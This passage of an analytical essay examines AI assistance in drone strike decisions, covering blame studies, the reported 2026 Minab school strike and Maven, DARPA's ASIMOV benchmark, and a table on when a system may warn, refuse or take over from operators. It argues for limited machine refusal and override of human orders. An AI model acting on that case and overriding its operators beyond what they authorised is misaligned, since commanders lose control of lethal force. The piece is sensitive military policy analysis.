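A 2019 US Air Force study cited by Devitt found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6% of drone pilots. The disorder is not the same as moral injury, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common moral injury is among them.

Refusal and takeover could add new kinds of distress. An operator whose drone refused to fire may feel guilty about the soldiers in the convoy, despite trying to save them. An operator who fired after a warning may replay that warning for years, even in the bomb version, where the strike may have been lawful and defensible. If an inquiry has established that operators were part of the cause but not at fault, telling them so plainly could help.

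Devitt suggests that software could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, or share it among a team. This might be sensible when operators assess damage after a strike, but it would be dangerous before one, because the most disturbing footage may show a child whom the operator needs to see. A safer proposal is for researchers to interview operators before a system enters service and ask at which points in a decision they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement and capable of deciding. If operators say they felt responsible but had no freedom to decide, the force has found a likely crumple zone before using the system.

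### How people assign blame

Experiments on blame show whom people hold responsible, which may differ from whom they should. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a dilemma close to the bomb version. Terrorists are preparing a suicide attack, military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike, and a child enters the blast zone. In the first of three studies, 720 people recruited online read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. They then judged whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

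The researchers left out people who rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Among the rest, these shares called the decision morally wrong:

| Decision | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launch the strike | 15% | 28% |

Blame followed a similar pattern. With the overall differences between decisions and between agents removed, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame on a 100-point scale for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it recurred in a second study of 549 people comparing the pilot with the AI.

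People held the pilot and the machines to the same standard, with between 80% and 83% saying that the human, drone or AI should launch the strike. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) later summarised research with similar findings. Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame comes from the chain of command. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved decision, while one who cancels is going against it. People may see a machine as less bound by its superiors.

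The third study, with 556 people, gave this explanation some support. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching. A pilot whom the commanders had given full authority received only 8.5 points more, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. With the word "autonomous" mostly removed from the story, the difference between the drone and the pilot was no longer significant.

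These results suggest that an operator who follows a robot's advice to hold fire, despite having approval to strike, might face more blame than the robot would for the same choice. None of the three studies tested an operator advised by a robot, because each story had a single decision-maker. Half of those who read about the drone were also excluded, so the results describe only people who were willing to judge a machine morally.

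Many people will blame a robot even for minor harms. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot wrongly told people that they had found too few objects to win $20. In interviews afterwards, 65% said that the robot was at least partly to blame. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, argues that societies should prepare for people to blame robots, especially those that learn. After a drone strike, blaming the robot could distract people from the responsibility of the commander who sent it.

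Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports an online survey of military personnel, policymakers, roboticists and the general public, which closed in October 2007. The survey distinguished a robot under a soldier's direct control from an autonomous one. Respondents blamed soldiers most, both for their own lethal errors and for those of a robot they controlled. They blamed robots least, but blamed an autonomous robot about twice as much as a controlled one. Forty percent held the autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. People with military experience blamed every party less than the other groups did. Most respondents (59%) thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

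The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, and only 11% of respondents were women. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analysed only the roboticists' answers quantitatively and compared the four groups qualitatively, so the differences between groups are only suggestive.

The survey also found that blame moved towards the designer as the soldier lost control. Respondents blamed the designer 31% less for the errors of a controlled robot than for those of an autonomous one. This pattern roughly fits Devitt's conditions for fair blame. After Elaine Herzberg's death, by contrast, only the person behind the wheel faced criminal liability, even though the car was driving itself.

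## When such assistance would be appropriate

Armed forces already use software in strike decisions, but mostly to find and rank targets. The US military's main system for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. Arab News reports that NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and that Israeli analysts reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with machine-learning systems.

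There is little public evidence that any armed force gives its operators software that advises them on whether a strike is lawful or morally right. Military Times writes that Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, but cites no source. Even if this is true, such a justification is not advice, because it is written on the assumption that the strike is lawful, whereas a lawyer advising a commander may conclude that it is unlawful.

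*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes a closer example, an Australian product called Athena AI that identifies people and objects an operator may not target. Its developers, some of them former soldiers, worked with philosophers, military ethicists and legal researchers. In one example, a vehicle drives through a town, and the people and buildings within reach of the weapon change from moment to moment. A machine can keep track of them and leave the judgement to the operator. This illustrates the product's intended use, but isn't evidence that anyone has relied on it in combat.

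### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance.

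An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) explains that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The Pentagon's software carried warnings that such records needed rechecking. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that commanders in a hurry set these warnings aside. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency".

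AI's role is less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for finding flaws in the data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). None of this establishes that an AI decided on the attack by itself, and the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October.

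The officers who ignored warnings and those who trusted the software too much could have been different people looking at different screens, or the same people, if a general label such as "out of date" worried them less than the lack of an alert from Maven reassured them.

Minab was not an ethical conflict, because no rule favoured hitting a school and the duty to check a target was settled. The case resembles the farmer version of the roadside example, except that the missing fact was already in a government computer. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

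A hearing in Washington on 16 September examined the speed of such targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the witnesses' main warning, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, who might have explained what human approval involves in practice. A week later, Democratic lawmakers complained to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

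### The rules on offer

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, covers autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed platforms, as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* explains. It therefore applies to a drone like the one above the country road. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Arab News notes that it does not require real-time human control.

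In January 2026, the department issued a memorandum on AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgment, but quotes no passage that does so. In May, a senator asked whether the department's rules were keeping pace with its spending on autonomous weapons, and Under Secretary Emil Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His answer suggests that the department still regarded the directive as in force, but that the requirement may not last in its present form.

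NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. An advisor that can show its reasons fits these principles better than one that cannot, but they do not specify which decisions it should advise on. The ICRC wants software for military decisions to support human judgement, not replace it. A display of facts about the roadside would easily meet that standard. A recommendation to fire with 20 seconds left might in practice replace the operator's judgement, even if it is nominally support.

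There is no treaty on the subject yet. In September 2026, a UN forum in Geneva ended three years of talks on autonomous weapons with a non-binding text. Arab News reports that 128 states backed a two-tier proposal to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed to target people directly, and to require human supervision of all others. The United States and Russia oppose binding negotiations, while 76 states support a binding instrument. The question went to a review conference in November.

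A ban of this kind would rule out a drone that takes over and fires at the man by the road. It would probably allow a drone that refuses to fire, because that drone doesn't select anyone to attack. But the rules mostly concern machines that use force, so they give a commander little guidance on software that questions an order to use force.

### Measuring ethical difficulty: ASIMOV

Someone would also have to test whether a system was fit for the task. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which builds no weapons, is trying to quantify this. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for a benchmark that measures both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a weapon is to act in it. It compares the result to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s.

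The method starts from the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors break each principle into attributes, then behaviours, then "observables", which a computer can record during a simulated mission. Examples are whether the weapon checked a list of forbidden targets, how much civilian damage it predicted, and whether it could have moved to another target. "Test ports" let testers read the software's intermediate steps as well as its final decision, so they could distinguish a drone that held fire because it recognised a child from one that held fire because it never detected the target.

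The contractors make scenarios harder by adding forces, weakening the radio links, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. In the second of two 12-month phases, scenarios may include perfidy, such as a feigned surrender, and orders that create dilemmas within the laws of war.

| Measure of the benchmark | What it means | Target, phase 1 | Target, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
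| Coverage | Share of cases that the benchmark can assess properly | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that return the correct readiness level despite small changes to the case | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | Not yet set |

In DARPA's example of repeatability, 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, giving 60%. Repeatability is useful to measure, but scores can be consistently wrong. The benchmark could reach every target and still rest on a poor ranking of what matters, which is why DARPA also planned a separate group to advise on ethics, law and society. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors and quoted the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, who did not know whether the aim was "even possible".

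DARPA's summary of the programme, *ASIMOV*, gives no results. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which describes a DARPA-funded project, comes closest to providing some. Several of the researchers work at Kitware, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors, and the paper uses ASIMOV's vocabulary without naming the programme. They divided the five principles into 135 observables and tested a simulated drone that had to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 versions of the mission, varying where the drone came from, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

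The drone recognised civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier scenarios. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test that counted only completed missions.

Their difficulty calculation is less convincing. For each observable, they rate several factors from 0 to 100 and take the lowest rating. In their example of spotting vehicles, the factors are daylight, rain, fog and altitude, so thick fog on a dry day counts as easy. They chose the lowest rating to avoid giving a drone too much credit. But if the factors were the weather and the distance between a child and the target, the scenario would be rated easy under a clear sky, however close the child stood.

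The scores can also rise when the drone does worse. In another worked example, three checks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks the drone passed, and the researchers report the share of checks passed separately as "confidence".

| Record over two runs | Score | Share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest check once | 40 | 83% |
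| Fails the easiest check both times | 50 | 67% |

The middle row comes from the researchers, and the other rows follow from their formula. A commander who looked only at the score would choose the worst of the three drones.

Two other projects test something closer to a clash of values. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) has a simulated weapon compare the protection of its own force with proportionality. The weapon runs through many scenarios, works out by itself how much weight to give each value, and decides whether to fire. The machine would thus take the step that the bomb version leaves to the operator, and the design assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both values. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the legal and moral risk when language models choose targets over many turns, because single-question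 tests can miss risks that build up.

All of these projects test what a machine decides, not how its users behave. A warning system could identify every civilian correctly and still make its users careless.

### Conditions on the situation

The first condition for such assistance is a settled rule, because without one nobody can say whether the robot's judgment is right. The robot can still supply facts without such a rule, but it should not refuse an order or recommend a strike. Even a settled rule can have exceptions. The ban on attacking hospitals is as settled as any in the laws of war, but a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack and ignore a warning to stop. A drone that refused every strike on a hospital would nearly always be right, but it would be wrong in the case its operator finds hardest. It should therefore refuse by default and give the operator a quick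 way to reach a person who can judge the exception.

Reliable facts matter more the closer the machine comes to using force. Minab shows how a record can look reliable because nobody has changed it for years. Each fact on the operator's screen should carry its date and source, so that the operator can distinguish "military site, record from 2013" from what the drone's camera shows now. Poor facts alone shouldn't keep the assistant silent, since a warning that nobody has checked a record since 2013 is among the most valuable things it could tell an operator.

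Operators need time to check a recommendation, but a refusal under a clear rule is most valuable when there is no time. Time may also be short because commanders chose to move quickly, and an assistant cannot give operators more time in that case. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Many people shared that work and had prepared some of it beforehand, so the figure is not the time that anyone spent on the school. But a school is a fixed target, so there was no risk that it would move during further checks. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

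People can correct the robot's mistakes when its actions are reversible, but few actions are reversible in every respect. Even a radio call to the convoy may reveal to a listening enemy that a drone is overhead. Before allowing the robot to act alone, a commander should ask who would be harmed if it made a mistake that nobody corrected in time.

### Conditions on the machine

Operators need to know how often the machine is wrong, and a single figure can mislead them. Military Times gives Maven's accuracy in identifying objects as roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times adds that it fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. An operator who knew only the average would expect six correct identifications in ten in bad weather and get fewer than three. An error rate also applies only to the version tested,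 and these figures are old and the software has probably changed. Operators also need separate error rates for different kinds of mistake, because missing a tank is very different from identifying a farmer as a fighter.

When values compete, the display should show them together, because the cadets who changed their answers after a mission assistant's advice mostly moved towards the latest recommendation. In the roadside case, one line could show both: "Child 2 m from target. Convoy 70 s away, four soldiers in lead truck." In the surrender version, a balanced display would be wrong because it would have to include an argument for shooting a man with his hands up, making a settled question seem open.

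A usable override lets people correct the machine's factual mistakes, but Minab shows the danger of making it too easy to use. According to CNN, commanders set the warnings aside because they were in a hurry. Anyone who sets aside a warning about an unchecked target should have to state a reason and, if time allows, get the agreement of someone whose success doesn't depend on the number of strikes. The delay will do some harm in an emergency, but it would have done very little in Minab, where the building had stood in the same place for years.

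### Conditions on the people

A trained operator knows how the system fails and can make the decision without it. Training should include cases where the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and cases where it is right but the operator feels sure it is wrong. But the people who reportedly set aside the warnings before Minab were senior commanders, not beginners. Training may not help much if an officer's superiors reward speed, and it may even teach people which warnings they can ignore without consequences.

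Advance authorisation by command should cover the kind of assistance, the place, the duration and the default action if the link fails. It lets someone decide without time pressure, but circumstances can change afterwards, for instance if a market opens beside the road the next day. It also does not correct a bad command. If the same officer sets the pace of strikes, switches constraints off and receives the reports of overrides, requiring that officer's authorisation protects nobody.

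These conditions are not equally important. Missing facts or too little time can be a reason to provide more information. The lack of a settled rule is a reason against refusal, no matter how well trained the operator is.

### The roadside case again

The table shows how the conditions apply to the four versions of the roadside case, assuming the system has known error rates, the operator has trained with it, and command has authorised each kind of help in advance.

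| Version | Inform | Advise | Warn | Refuse | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb: a lawful target with a child beside him | Yes, with the child and the convoy shown together | Point out options and arguments, but do not recommend firing or holding fire | Yes, about facts the operator may have missed, such as the child | No | No, while the operator is responding |
| Farmer: the man may be digging a ditch | Yes, including what the camera has not seen | Yes: look from another angle, call the convoy | Yes: in doubt, treat him as a civilian | Only a short pause to ask what the operator knows | No |
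| Surrender: raised hands, order to fire | Yes | Yes: hold fire | Yes | Yes, with an override only to correct the facts | Only to divert a missile already in flight |
| Silence: the operator does not respond | Yes, to a second operator or the convoy | Yes, to a second operator | Yes, to the convoy | No order to refuse | Warn the convoy and keep watching, but do not fire |

Some of these entries are harder to judge than others. "Advise" covers recommendations as different as calling the convoy, which is harmless in almost any version, and killing someone. The pause in the farmer version is hardest to defend when the convoy is seconds away and the operator has good information that the drone lacks. The operator should then be able to end the pause with one spoken sentence, such as "ground patrol saw him lay the shell", which the system records.

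The entry on silence leaves out strikes that a commander has ordered in advance, because those would fall under the rules on autonomous weapons rather than any rule about assistance.

### Those who would give the machine no role

Some people would reject most of this table. At a UN meeting in June 2026, non-governmental organisations called for a moratorium on AI in lethal decisions, including automated targeting, until firm global safeguards are in place. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) raises the concern that using AI in value judgements could separate legal from moral responsibility. An officer might be liable for a strike without having made the judgement behind it.

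Political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI does not change who is responsible for a mistake but can make people feel less responsible, which may make them readier to use force. This concern applies even to an assistant that only warns, because operators who expect it to object to unlawful strikes may take its silence as permission. Bloomberg reported that some staff preparing targets in Iran expected Maven to check whether strikes were lawful, although Palantir denies that this was the company's job.

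The objection is a strong reason to keep machines out of the weighing in the bomb version, and to state on the screen what the system has not checked. It is weaker against a narrow refusal, such as refusing to fire on a man with his hands up, because the operator's undivided sense of responsibility does not help the man if the operator shoots him.

### Those who think withholding it costs lives

Others think that leaving people to work without help is the greater danger. The school in Minab had its own website and was active on social media. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that would automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. After the strike came to light, Palantir built tools to search the intelligence again for reasons to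 disqualify a target.

It is uncertain whether such a check would have saved the children, since commanders already had warnings and went ahead. But a notice that a record is out of date is easy to dismiss when it applies to much of the target list, as it did here. A notice that the building has a school's website is much harder to dismiss, and the reader then knows exactly what to look for in the satellite image. A check of this kind meets most of the conditions: the rule is settled, a person can confirm the fact, there is time, and taking a school off the list is reversible. An armed force that could run the check with few resources would therefore have little excuse for not doing so.

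Whether the assistance reduces civilian harm depends on how the force uses the time it gains. Semafor points out that automation can increase the number of strikes, so total errors may rise even if each strike becomes more precise. Suppose 2 in every 100 strikes hit the wrong place, and a new check halves this to 1. If the force then carries out 300 strikes in the time 100 used to take, mistaken strikes rise from 2 to 3. A fair trial of the assistance would therefore count civilian deaths over the whole campaign as well as errors per strike.
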